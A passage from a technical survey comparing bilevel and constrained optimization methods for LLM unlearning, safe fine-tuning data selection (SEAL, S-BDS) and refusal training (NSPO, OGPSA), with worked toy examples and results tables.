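|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BLADE | 11.0 | 0.0 | 65.8 | 0.823 |
| No repair steps (K = 0) | 7.2 | 0.0 | 63.1 | 0.819 |
| No clamp (τ = 1) | 16.1 | 0.3 | 60.4 | 0.780 |
| Forgetting in the inner loop | 37.2 | 64.3 | 65.1 | 0.506 |
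| All weights trainable | 0.2 | 0.0 | 30.6 | 0.459 |
| No limit (λ = ρ = 0) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 9.2 | 0.233 |
| NPO forget loss | 45.7 | 99.7 | 66.2 | 0.009 |
| PDU's forget loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.000 |

The limit on the retain loss matters much more than the bilevel structure. Removing the repair steps barely changes the composite, but keeping them and removing the limit makes the model lose most of the knowledge it was meant to retain. Both results fit the estimate that the repair steps are tiny. The repair steps helped more consistently on the news articles, where using three steps was better than using zero at each of the eight limits tested, though six steps were no better than three.

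The swapped version is the only reported experiment that exchanges BLADE's two goals between the loops. Its composite score was 0.506, against 0.823 for the full method in the same single run and 0.818 on average over five runs. Retention hardly suffered, but the model could still recite much of the books. The argument for repairing first predicts the opposite failure, in which forgetting in the inner loop wrecks the model. The authors explain that λ grew without bound and suppressed forgetting. A simpler explanation, if each loop kept its original optimizer, is that forgetting was now trained with the tiny steps and retention with Adam.

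Reisizadeh and colleagues rejected retention first as the worse model, both conceptually and in their tests. Their verdict contradicts BLADE's less than it seems to. Each paper tested the order it rejected by reversing an algorithm designed for the other order. The papers also used different losses and step rules, and neither compared exact solutions of the two bilevel problems.

### Two ends of one curve

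If some weights minimize both losses, it makes no difference which loss is minimized first. Minimizing the retain loss among the minimizers of the forget loss gives exactly the weights that minimize both, and so does minimizing the forget loss among the minimizers of the retain loss. Clamped entropy makes such weights more likely to exist, because many weights minimize it.

If no weights minimize both losses, the two orders lead to opposite ends of a trade-off curve. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both losses and better on one. Models that no other model dominates are called Pareto-optimal, and their pairs of losses form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front (Khosrowshahli, Asobiela and colleagues, *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning*, 2026). For L_r = θ² and L_f = (θ−1)², every θ from 0 to 1 is Pareto-optimal. Retention first gives θ = 0, with no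 forgetting, and forgetting first gives θ = 1, with a retain loss of 1. According to *Efficient anytime algorithms to solve the bi-objective Next Release Problem* (2024), a problem with two objectives generally has two such solutions, one for each order, and is trivial otherwise.

Both ends are poor choices because a small increase in one loss greatly reduces the other. Moving from θ = 0 until the retain loss reaches 0.01 reduces the forget loss from 1 to 0.81, and the same holds with the losses swapped when starting from θ = 1. Allowing a tolerance moves the solution away from the end, and the order of the objectives then largely stops mattering. Minimizing L_f subject to L_r ≤ 0.25 and minimizing L_r subject to L_f ≤ 0.25 both give θ = 0.5. The developer then chooses which loss to limit. PDU limits the retain loss, SAUL limits the forget loss, and *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) works out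 both versions for a single weight update.

### Finding the point with a multiplier

Entesari and colleagues adjust the multiplier λ during training to reach the point set by the limit ε. Their method, PDU, first trains for a few epochs with λ fixed, then changes λ after each step in proportion to L_r − ε, using the same rate for increases and decreases. In the one-weight example with a limit of 0.25, λ settles at 1, and the weighted sum L_f + L_r is smallest at θ = 0.5.

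This can fail if the trade-off curve isn't convex. Suppose a developer can choose only among three models.

| Model | Forget loss | Retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |

No model dominates C, and C is the right choice when the retain loss is limited to 0.7. But no weighted sum selects it, because the sum favours A when λ is below 1 and B when λ is above 1. If the multiplier rose after A and fell after B, the selected model would alternate between the two forever. A squared penalty like BLADE's can make C the minimum, but here ρ would have to exceed 13, and BLADE uses 0.1. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues observed that PDU's retain loss kept oscillating during training. Possible causes include a curve of this shape and a multiplier that changes too fast.

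PDU's forget loss is the squared gap between the largest and the average logit, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. It is zero when all logits are equal, so finite weights can attain its minimum too. It also controls the probability of every token, which entropy doesn't. With 32,000 tokens, a gap of 5 guarantees that no token has a probability above 0.5 per cent. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call this loss unbounded. It has no upper limit, but training lowers it, and it cannot fall below zero. Its scale may explain why it collapses inside BLADE. A gap of 20 gives a loss of 400, whereas clamped entropy never exceeds 7.3, and a multiplier that starts at 1 cannot protect retention against a loss that large.

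Entesari and colleagues' method had the best forgetting score on all four models tabulated in their own tests on TOFU with a tenth of the authors to forget. On the news articles, Llama-2-7B's score on the retain questions fell from 55.5 to 39.7 per cent, so a limit on the retain loss does not guarantee a similar limit on lost knowledge. An average can also hide damage to particular examples. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) avoids averaging on the forget side by giving each of 400 forget examples four constraints, each with its own multiplier. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) separates out the retained data that is closely related to the forget data. Its first stage increases the forget loss while holding the loss on the less related retained data at its starting value.

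### Combining the gradients

A developer can also express a priority in each update instead of in the final solution. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) projects the forget gradient to be orthogonal to the retain gradients, much as OrthoGrad does, but measures distances and angles using the optimizer's scaling. This is BLUR's projection with the roles of the forget and retain gradients exchanged.

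Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Large Language Model Unlearning*, give neither goal priority. They make each gradient orthogonal to the others and average the results, which gives a direction that improves every objective. The next table adds two more rules to the example used for BLUR, where the forget gradient is (1, 0) and the retain gradient is (−2, 1). Changes are first-order, per unit of step size.

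| Rule | Direction to step against | Change in forget loss | Change in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | (−1, 1) | +1 | −3 |
| BLUR with γ = 1 | (1, 1) | −1 | +1 |
| Retain gradient plus projected forget gradient | (−1.8, 1.4) | +1.8 | −5 |
| Common descent | (0.1, 0.7) | −0.1 | −0.5 |

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two priorities directly. Its method, SAGO, compares the forget and retain gradients weight by weight. Where their signs agree it uses the forget gradient, and where they conflict it uses only the retain gradient, so no weight moves against retention. After unlearning biology, the SAGO model scored 26.0 per cent on the hazardous questions and 54.1 on MMLU, against 27.6 and 53.5 for BLUR-RMU. In cybersecurity the scores were 26.2 and 59.7, against 25.6 and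 55.6. These results favour putting retention first, but the two methods also used different forget losses, and BLUR-RMU's original paper reported a higher MMLU score of 57.0. In a cleaner comparison, which used gradient ascent and the standard retain loss throughout, replacing the plain sum with a retention-first projection raised MMLU from 25.1 to 53.0 in the biology test, with no loss of forgetting.

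By definition, common descent stops at any Pareto-stationary point, where some weighted average of the gradients is zero. If the original model already minimizes the retain loss, its retain gradient is zero, so the model is stationary before it has forgotten anything. In the one-weight example, every point from 0 to 1 is stationary, so the method would stay wherever it started. The formulation doesn't include the developer's preference among points on the curve, so the result depends on the starting weights and the stopping rule.

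Real models start some way from the curve, where the method can help. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on data that included harmful answers and then made it forget them. The share of harmful responses fell from 79.2 to 3.5 per cent, and fluency improved slightly. Gradient ascent in a weighted sum reduced the share to 5.5 per cent. Pan and colleagues had also replaced gradient ascent with a loss that is bounded below, so the rule for combining gradients explains only part of the difference. Khosrowshahli and colleagues compared a similar rule with a weighted sum on the same losses, using an image classifier. When the classifier had to forget half of its training images and predict evenly across the classes for them, its average gap to a retrained model on four measures was 6.8 percentage points with the rule and 10.7 with the weighted sum.

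## Choosing fine-tuning data that keeps a model safe, in SEAL

BLUR, OFMU and BLADE optimize only the model's parameters. SEAL also optimizes a weight for each training example, which makes safe fine-tuning a general bilevel problem. The leader sets how much each example counts, and the follower trains a model on the weighted data.

Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on new data can undo its refusals, sometimes even when the data look harmless. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this common problem. It is meant for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, and for datasets too large to check by hand. The method also needs a trusted dataset of safe answers.

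Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the standard loss on fine-tuning example i, and F(θ) for the average loss on the safe dataset. The problem is

$$\min_{\omega}\;F(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\,G(\omega,\theta'),\qquad G(\omega,\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma_i(\omega)\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The data weights σᵢ come from a softmax, σᵢ = e^{ωᵢ}/Σⱼe^{ωⱼ}, so they are positive and sum to one. With a good ω, a model trained on the weighted data also fits the safe data.

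Solving the lower level afresh for every ω would be far too slow. Shen and colleagues therefore replace the constraint by a penalty. Writing v(ω) for the lowest value of G at a given ω, they minimize

$$(1-\gamma)\,F(\theta)+\gamma\,\big(G(\omega,\theta)-v(\omega)\big)$$

over ω and θ together, with γ between 0 and 1. This is the same as adding G − v to F with a weight of γ/(1−γ). Because θ is free to lower F wherever G is tied, the penalty follows the optimistic reading.

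Each step of the algorithm draws one safe example s and one fine-tuning example j, and makes three updates.

1. The model θ learns from both: θ ← θ − β[(1−γ)∇ℓₛ(θ) + γσⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ)].
2. A second model, θ̂, learns only from the fine-tuning data: θ̂ ← θ̂ − βσⱼ∇ℓⱼ(θ̂).
3. The selector compares them: ω ← ω − α[ℓⱼ(θ) − ℓⱼ(θ̂)]∇σⱼ(ω).

If θ has a loss of 1.0 on example j and θ̂ has a loss of 0.2, learning the safe data has probably made this example harder to fit, so the third update lowers its data weight. After two or three passes, the developer ranks the examples by weight, keeps about the top 80 per cent, and fine-tunes the original safety-trained model on them with equal weights.

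### Danskin's theorem

The third update needs the slope of v. If θ* is the only minimizer of G at the current ω, Danskin's theorem gives

$$\nabla v(\omega)=\nabla_\omega G(\omega,\theta^*).$$

SEAL needs no Hessian because it can treat the trained model, θ*, as fixed. A small change in ω moves θ*, but G is flat in θ at its minimum, so to first order the movement doesn't affect the loss.

When there are several minimizers in a closed and bounded set, the slope of v in any direction is the lowest of the slopes given by the individual minimizers. Suppose training has two valleys. In one, the model fits example 1 perfectly and has a loss of 1 on example 2. In the other, it fits example 2 perfectly and has a loss of 1 on example 1. If the examples have weights w and 1−w, the lowest weighted loss is the smaller of w and 1−w, which has a kink at w = ½. At that point the formula gives a slope of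 1 or −1, depending on which valley θ̂ is in. The formula still holds with several minimizers if they all have the same loss on each example.

Shen and colleagues assume that the theorem's conditions hold. Even when they do, the theorem describes the lowest fine-tuning loss, not the hyper-objective. Models that tie for the lowest fine-tuning loss can match on every fine-tuning example and still behave very differently on the safe data.

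### Win rates

For the main experiments, Shen and colleagues mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions from the SlimOrca dataset with 22,000 potentially unsafe exchanges. They used another 112,000 SlimOrca examples as the safe dataset. The table gives win rates, the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to that of a baseline model fine-tuned on all the data. The baseline therefore scores 50. HH tests helpful and harmless dialogue, HEx-PHI consists of harmful requests, and SlimOrca represents the task to be learned.

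| Method | Llama-3-8B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Merlinite-7B: HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 50.8 | 50.8 | 56.3 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 50.0 |
| DSIR | 57.6 | 55.8 | 54.0 | 62.3 | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| SafeInstr | 58.0 | 54.2 | 64.5 | 64.4 | 53.6 | 62.9 |
| SEAL | 60.2 | 53.9 | 69.3 | 76.7 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.2 | 53.9 | 77.3 | 76.4 | 53.8 | 64.9 |

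DSIR picks examples whose word statistics resemble the safe dataset, and SafeInstr adds a few safety examples to the full data. SEAL beat random selection by an average of 8.5 points on Llama and 9.7 on Merlinite. On the smaller Pythia-2.8B, it did better on HH (62.2 against 54.2) but slightly worse on HEx-PHI (54.5 against 55.5). When the fine-tuning data were already harmless, SEAL improved on standard fine-tuning by an average of 1.5 points, compared with 0.8 for random selection.

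The setting suits SEAL in two ways. The safe dataset and the harmless part of the fine-tuning data both come from SlimOrca, so the method could identify much of the harmless data by recognizing SlimOrca's style. And about a fifth of the fine-tuning examples are potentially unsafe, so 80 per cent is almost exactly the right share to keep.

SEAL's learned ranking improved safety more than random selection did when training used 80 per cent of the data, but it had no advantage at 20 per cent. With 80 per cent, SEAL raised Merlinite's average safety win rate by 19.1 points, compared with 5.0 for random selection. With 20 per cent, the gains were about 14 points for SEAL and 15.2 for random selection. Training on a fifth of the data took 3 hours instead of 13, and a shorter run leaves the model closer to the safety-trained one it started from.

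### Leaving out the second model

Keeping θ̂ in memory is expensive, so the experiments used a variant without it. Shen and colleagues argue that a large enough model can fit every fine-tuning example almost perfectly. Then v(ω) is about zero for every ω, its slope is zero too, and the third update becomes

$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\alpha\,\ell_j(\theta)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

The simpler variant no longer corrects for how hard each text is to predict. For example, suppose a harmless but unpredictable text has a loss of 2 under both models, while a harmful but predictable text has a loss of 1 under θ and 0.2 under θ̂. The full method lowers the harmful text's data weight and leaves the harmless text's weight unchanged. If the two texts start with equal weights, the simpler variant pushes the harmless text's weight down twice as hard as the harmful text's, because its loss under θ is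 twice as large.

In a full pass over the data, the update that needs less computation raises the data weight of examples whose loss is below the weighted average and lowers the others, so the weights depend on what θ has learned. For Llama, γ started at 0 and rose by 0.03 per pass for three passes, so θ learned almost entirely from the safe data. The printed softmax makes this imbalance even greater, because the average data weight is 1/112,000 unless the code rescales it. SEAL as tested is therefore close to training a model on the safe data and then dropping the fine-tuning examples on which its loss is highest. This much simpler method would be a useful baseline, since it needs no bilevel problem.

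### When one model fits every example

The assumption behind the variant that needs less computation also undermines the bilevel problem. If some model has zero loss on every example, then for any positive data weights the minimizers of G are exactly the models with zero loss on every example, so changing the weights doesn't change which models minimize G.

Consider a model with two weights, a and b. One fine-tuning example has the loss (a−1)², the other has (b−1)², and the safe loss is (b+1)². With data weights w₁ and w₂, the lower level minimizes

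$$w_1(a-1)^2+w_2(b-1)^2.$$

If all the data weights are positive, however small, the only solution is (1, 1), where the safe loss is 4. If w₂ is exactly zero, b can take any value. The optimistic choice is then b = −1, which gives a safe loss of 0, while on the pessimistic reading the safe loss has no upper limit. But softmax weights are never zero, so SEAL's hyper-objective is 4 for every ω.

The penalized problem still favours a small w₂. With λ = γ/(1−γ), the best b for a given w₂ brings F + λG down to

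$$\frac{4\lambda w_2}{1+\lambda w_2},$$

which goes to zero with w₂ for every finite λ. When an example counts for little, the model can afford not to fit it. The selector therefore gets a useful signal from a penalty that the exact problem would replace with a strict constraint.

Unfinished training has a similar effect. If we start from the safe value b = −1 and take gradient steps of size 0.1 on the weighted loss, the safe loss after 20 steps is 3.09 when w₂ = 0.5 but only 0.13 when w₂ = 0.05. After 1,000 steps, it is almost exactly 4 in both cases.

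The final cut has a different effect because dropping the second example sets its data weight to zero, which leaves b unchanged. A safety-trained model with b = −1 remains safe, but a model that starts at b = 1 remains unsafe. If one model can fit all the data, any benefit from SEAL must therefore come from incomplete optimization and from the starting point. For a linear model with squared loss, gradient descent from a given start reaches the same solution for all positive data weights. In a deep network, the data weights can change the path training takes, and therefore which of the tied solutions it reaches.

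Two experiments could test this with a few hundred examples, which a language model can fit closely. The first would train with each of several fixed sets of positive data weights until the loss on every example is near zero, measuring safety along the way. Differences in safety that come from incomplete training should shrink as training continues. The second would use SEAL's selected examples to fine-tune both the safety-trained model and a copy already trained on the discarded examples. If the safety comes from the starting point, the copy should remain unsafe.

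Real fine-tuning data may violate the assumption, for instance when two examples answer the same question differently. Suppose a third example, with data weight w₃, has the loss (b+1)². The lower-level solution is then a compromise, and the safe loss is (2w₂/(w₂+w₃))², which is 1 when w₂ = w₃ and 0.25 when w₃ = 3w₂. A bilevel selector therefore has an effect here even with perfect training, but the assumption behind the variant that uses less compute is false in this case.

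### A theory built on perfect fit

Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, explicitly assume a perfect fit. They also assume that no model is optimal for both the safe data and the whole fine-tuning set. They call an example useful if some minimizer of the safe loss fits it exactly, and they prove that the best selector puts all its weight on useful examples. In the two-weight model, this means w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. These weights are possible because they allow infinite entries in ω, so their solution is the optimistic one at zero data weight.

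A second theorem compares selection with simple mixing, which minimizes ρ times the average fine-tuning loss plus 1−ρ times the safe loss. Selection reaches a lower safe loss whenever ρ exceeds a threshold, which is ⅔ in the two-weight model. But training on the safe data alone also reaches the lowest possible safe loss. The purpose of selection is to learn something from the fine-tuning data as well, and the bilevel objective doesn't reward that. If another harmless example has the loss (c−1)², putting all the data weight on the first example is still optimal, although the model may then never learn c. The practical rule of keeping 80 per cent of the data prevents this, but it isn't part of the bilevel problem.

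They also prove that a gradient method can solve the penalized problem for a single-layer transformer. One condition is that the vocabulary has at least as many entries as the two datasets have response tokens in total. A thousand answers of 100 tokens each would require 100,000 entries.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SEAL's mixture of ordinary and unsafe data. Selection reached a safe loss of 0.85, compared with 0.88 for equal mixing and 0.92 for random selection. The loss on the selected fine-tuning data was 1.25, so the model was far from fitting it perfectly. When they had the model rewrite the answers to the lowest-ranked tenth of the questions instead of discarding them, the safe loss fell to 0.82 and the fine-tuning loss to 1.02. The drop in fine-tuning loss is hard to interpret if the evaluation included rewritten answers, because a model naturally has a low loss on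 text it wrote.

### Starting points as tie-breaking rules

The starting point also matters in bilevel problems other than SEAL's. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, observe that common algorithms follow neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic reading. A cold start trains the lower level from the same initial weights after every upper-level change. With quadratic objectives, gradient descent then converges to the minimizer closest to those weights. A warm start continues from the weights the last round produced, so the result depends on the whole history of upper-level choices.

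In the two-weight model, a cold start from b = −1 with w₂ = 0 gives a safe loss of 0. If an earlier round with w₂ = 0.5 has already moved b to 1, a warm start with the same data weights as the cold start gives a safe loss of 4.

Vicol and colleagues show that a warm-started model can retain much of what it learned from earlier versions of its training data. They compressed 10,000 images of handwritten digits into a single synthetic image with an adjustable label, which they updated together with a linear classifier. This classifier reached 90.8 per cent accuracy on the original images because it had learned from every version of the synthetic image. A new classifier trained only on the final version reached 12.9 per cent, barely better than guessing among ten digits. Selector training in SEAL is also a warm start, but the developer discards that model and retrains from the original one, so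 selector training can affect the win rates only through the ranking.

*Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (2023) studies cold starts that stop after a fixed number of steps, which Vicol and colleagues did not study. This case is closer to ordinary fine-tuning.

A starting-point rule can also be part of the problem's definition. In *Non-Convex Bilevel Games with Critical Point Selection Maps*, Arbel and Mairal (2022) define a selection map φ(x, y), which takes the leader's choice x and the follower's current position y and returns a stationary point of the lower level. If y is already stationary, φ must return y. Following the gradient downhill from y until it vanishes gives such a map if the path is guaranteed to converge. The leader then minimizes F(x, φ(x, y)), which has a definite value even when the lower level has many solutions.

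Arbel and Mairal prove that this map changes smoothly with x near a local minimum if the stationary points form a smooth surface whose dimension equals the number of upper-level variables plus the number of flat directions in G. If w₂ is the leader's only variable and b is the follower's, then for positive w₂ there are no flat directions and the stationary points form the line b = 1, which has the required dimension of 1. At w₂ = 0 and b = −1 there is one flat direction, so the required dimension is 2, but the stationary points nearby form only the line w₂ = 0. The condition fails there, and φ jumps from −1 to 1 as soon as w₂ becomes positive. A selection map removes the ambiguity from SEAL's problem, but it doesn't remove the jump at the data weights that matter most.

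When the follower is already at a minimum and the condition holds, the derivative of φ involves the same pseudoinverse that Masiha and colleagues later derived for the optimistic choice. If the model fits every example exactly, this derivative is zero when the data weights are positive, so an exact gradient would not change the selector.

### Weight that piles up on a few examples

Data weighting can go wrong even when the lower level has a unique solution. *A Challenge in Reweighting Data with Bilevel Optimization* (Ivanova and Ablin, 2023) studied this problem for strongly convex losses with warm starts. If the selector learns much faster than the model, its updates are all based on nearly the same model. The example whose gradient agrees best with the upper-level gradient keeps gaining weight, and in the simplest case it ends up with all of it. More generally, if the selector converges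 while the model is frozen, the number of examples with nonzero data weight is normally at most the number of model weights. SEAL trained about seven million adapter weights on 112,000 examples, so this limit has little effect there.

The effect was tested on 8,000 images of digits, 90 per cent of them mislabelled. When the selector's learning rate was between 0.1 and 100 times the model's, the method found the correctly labelled images, and the classifier did nearly as well as one trained on those alone. The method was about a thousand times slower at the lower end of that range than at the upper end. At much higher ratios, the data weights concentrated on a few images, eventually on one, and accuracy fell.

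Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, found a milder concentration of weight in SEAL itself, where the top 5 per cent of examples in Shen and colleagues' data held 42 per cent of the total. The remaining weights were so small that their order was unreliable, which matters when the cutoff is at 80 per cent. Their method, S-BDS, adds a term that rewards evenly spread weights, which reduced the top 5 per cent's share to 13 per cent. Like SEAL, S-BDS assumes near-perfect fit. If the fit were perfect and training were complete, any set of positive data weights would give the same safe loss, and the new term would make all the weights equal.

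Both methods were tested on medical advice. The 25,000 candidate examples included 5,000 high-risk answers, and each selection method kept 80 per cent of the candidates. The safe rate is the percentage of answers that a judge model rated as safe for patients, and the health score measures medical quality.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe rate | Health score | Qwen3-8B: safe rate | Health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
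| All candidates | 57.3 | 15.1 | 79.8 | 30.8 |
| Random selection | 62.9 | 14.6 | 81.8 | 31.2 |
| SEAL | 64.7 | 18.9 | 82.6 | 31.3 |
| S-BDS | 69.3 | 19.0 | 85.6 | 31.8 |

Random selection accounts for 5.6 of the 7.4 points by which SEAL improved Llama's safe rate. As with the 20 per cent cut on Merlinite, much of the benefit seems to come from training on less data, although these figures come from a single random seed. S-BDS has a clearer advantage.

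Other successors change what they select. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) drops individual tokens instead of whole examples and reports better safety than SEAL. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) uses a bilevel penalty to pick a single safety example that repairs a model after fine-tuning. Its selection variables are each 0 or 1, so an example can have exactly zero weight.

Shi and colleagues also varied how often training drew on the safety-oriented data rather than on 50,000 unscreened medical examples. Raising the safety share from a half to three quarters increased Llama's safe rate from 55.6 to 64.2 per cent and lowered its health score from 21.3 to 20.1. The 8.6-point gain in safe rate is nearly twice the difference between S-BDS and SEAL, and it came from changing one weight in an ordinary weighted sum.

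## Training refusals while holding capabilities fixed

SEAL starts from a model that already refuses harmful requests. Developers produce such models through refusal training, which rewards a model for declining them. This training often weakens some of the model's other abilities, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. The goals of refusing harmful requests and preserving other abilities resemble those of unlearning, except that the model may keep hazardous knowledge as long as its outputs don't reveal it.

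Let L_s be the refusal loss, which is the average of −log(probability of refusing) over a set of harmful prompts. Let L_c be the capability loss, which is the standard loss on good answers to a set of ordinary questions. A simple bilevel problem can put safety first,

$$\min_\theta\; L_c(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}L_s(\theta'),$$

or capabilities first,

$$\min_\theta\; L_s(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}L_c(\theta').$$

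With safety first, the upper level picks the most capable model among those that refuse every harmful prompt in the set. With capabilities first, it picks the model that refuses best among those that answer the ordinary questions as well as possible. (As with forgetting, the logarithm never reaches its minimum at finite weights, so a practical version needs a tolerance or a bounded loss.)

### Refusing everything and refusing well

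The refusal loss depends only on harmful prompts, so a model that refuses every request has the same refusal loss as one that refuses only harmful requests. The capability loss penalizes refusals of harmless questions, but only those in its dataset. The typical result is over-refusal, where a model declines other harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

Suppose a model computes a refusal score au + bv, where 1 means refuse and 0 means answer. The feature u is 1 if the prompt contains an alarming word, and v is 1 if the request is harmful.

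| Prompt | u | v | Right score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill my neighbour? | 1 | 1 | 1 | a + b |
| What is the capital of France? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 1 | 0 | 0 | a |

If the training data contain only the questions about the neighbour and about France, every pair with a + b = 1 minimizes both losses, whichever is minimized first. The Python question, which is about stopping a computer program, gets the score a, which can be any number. With squared loss, gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5). From (0.4, 0), a model that already gives some weight to alarming words, it ends at (0.7, 0.3). The starting point and the optimizer therefore determine the Python question's score, which the developer cares about but neither loss measures. Adding the Python question to the capability set leaves a = 0 and b = 1 as the only solution.

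### NSPO and the null space of general data

In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) formulate refusal training as a constrained optimization problem. Training must minimize a safety loss while keeping the model's general performance within a tolerance ε of the original model's. Their algorithm, NSPO, restricts how the weights can change instead of measuring general performance during training.

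The safety training uses reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model writes several answers, and a separate safety classifier scores them. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. If two of four answers score 1 and two score 0, the safe answers get an advantage of +1 and the unsafe ones −1. A flat refusal gets the same +1 as a safe answer that helps the user. Once all four answers are safe, the advantages are all zero and the prompt no longer affects training. The reward therefore has the same tie as the refusal loss.

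The restriction on the weights works as follows.

1. Run 1,000 general examples, drawn from common sense, mathematics and code, through the original model. For each weight matrix W, record the vectors that enter it, one per token, as the columns of a matrix K.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. If an eigenvalue is close to zero, the general examples hardly use the corresponding direction.
3. Collect the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are at most 0.0005 in a matrix Û. The other eigenvectors span the protected subspace.
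4. At every training step, multiply the safety gradient for W by ÛÛᵀ, which removes everything that lies in the protected subspace.

The total change Δ from such steps satisfies ΔK ≈ 0, so (W + Δ)K ≈ WK. The updated matrix therefore gives nearly the same output as before on every recorded vector.

In the refusal score example, the weights are (a, b) and the Python question has features (1, 0). If that question is among the general examples, the gradient can change only b, and training from (0, 0) ends at the right answer, (0, 1). If it isn't, training again ends at (0.5, 0.5). A crime writer's harmless question might have the same features as a real threat, (1, 1). If that question is among the general examples, a + b can't change, so the model never learns to refuse.

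For the recorded examples, the protection is stronger than a first-order one. If ΔK is exactly zero in every layer and all other weights stay frozen, the first layer passes on the same vectors as before, so the second layer receives its recorded inputs, and so on up to the output. The model's predictions on the 1,000 examples therefore stay the same however long training continues. NSPO computes the null space only once, so all its steps stay within the same set of weights.

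In its exact form, NSPO is therefore a method for a simple bilevel problem that puts capabilities first. The lower-level objective is the squared change in the recorded outputs. Its minimum is known to be zero because the original model attains it. The upper-level objective is the safety loss, which NSPO lowers within the lower level's solution set. This problem differs from the constrained problem that Niu and colleagues wrote down, because two models can perform equally well on general tasks even when their layers produce different outputs.

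In practice the constraint is only approximate. The general examples contain far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so the exact null space may contain only the zero vector. The threshold of 0.0005 then acts as a tolerance, so a change of length δ in the permitted directions alters the recorded outputs by at most 0.0005δ² in total squared distance. Adam can also weaken the protection, because it roughly equalizes the sizes of its first steps across coordinates. It would turn the gradient (1, −2), which is orthogonal to the vector (2, 1), into (1, −1), which is not. The guarantee of Niu and colleagues covers plain gradient steps.

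They also prove that a small enough step along the projected gradient doesn't make the safety objective worse. This holds for any orthogonal projection, but it doesn't guarantee improvement, because the projected gradient can be zero, as it is in the crime writer's case.

### What NSPO achieved

Niu and colleagues trained two chat models on 11,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In the table, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench show the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with, so lower is better. GSM8K measures mathematics, and AlpacaEval is the model's win rate against an older model at following general instructions. W-DOOR combines training on safe answers with an NPO loss on harmful ones, and BFPO trains on helpfulness and safety in a single objective.

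| Model | Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 7.5 | 34.2 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
| | W-DOOR | 2.8 | 30.5 | 71.1 | 91.6 |
| | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 78.3 | 97.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 76.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 13.8 | 41.9 | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| | W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 57.9 | 76.0 |
| | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

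The Qwen models trained with W-DOOR and with NSPO comply with the same share of HarmBench prompts, but their mathematics scores differ by 24 points. NSPO preserved mathematics performance on both Qwen and Llama, though Llama lost 2.9 points on AlpacaEval.

The projection seems to be much of the reason the models became safe without losing their general abilities. When Niu and colleagues left it out, the same reinforcement learning made the models safe but damaged those abilities. The usual remedy, a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions, protected the abilities but weakened safety. It was also slower, taking 108 seconds per training step on Llama, compared with 85 seconds for the projection.

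The mathematics examples used to build the null space came from GSM8K, which is also one of the tests. That overlap probably doesn't explain the result, because Qwen still scored 83.2 on GSM8K with a null space built from code alone. Different kinds of text may use many of the same directions inside a model, in which case a null space built from one kind could help preserve performance on others. The paper has no over-refusal score, although its appendix includes a grading prompt for OR-Bench, an over-refusal test.

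### OGPSA and its two protected directions

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) proposed orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), a method meant to protect capabilities using the gradients of their losses. It uses 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.

1. Compute the average loss gradient on a batch of helpfulness examples, and another on a batch of truthfulness examples.
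2. Turn the two gradients into perpendicular vectors of length 1, which form the columns of a matrix U. If the gradients are nearly parallel, keep only one.
3. At each training step, replace the safety gradient g by g − UUᵀg.
4. Recompute U after a fixed number of steps.

For example, if the reference gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), U spans the first two weights, and projection changes a safety gradient of (2, −1, 3) to (0, 0, 3). Sun and colleagues prove that the projected step lowers the safety loss faster than any other step of the same length that leaves both reference losses unchanged to first order. They state that this result is local and doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities.

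NSPO protects how the model processes every recorded token, while OGPSA protects only two average losses. A step orthogonal to an average gradient can still improve one answer and worsen another, as in the speech experiments of Shamsian and colleagues.

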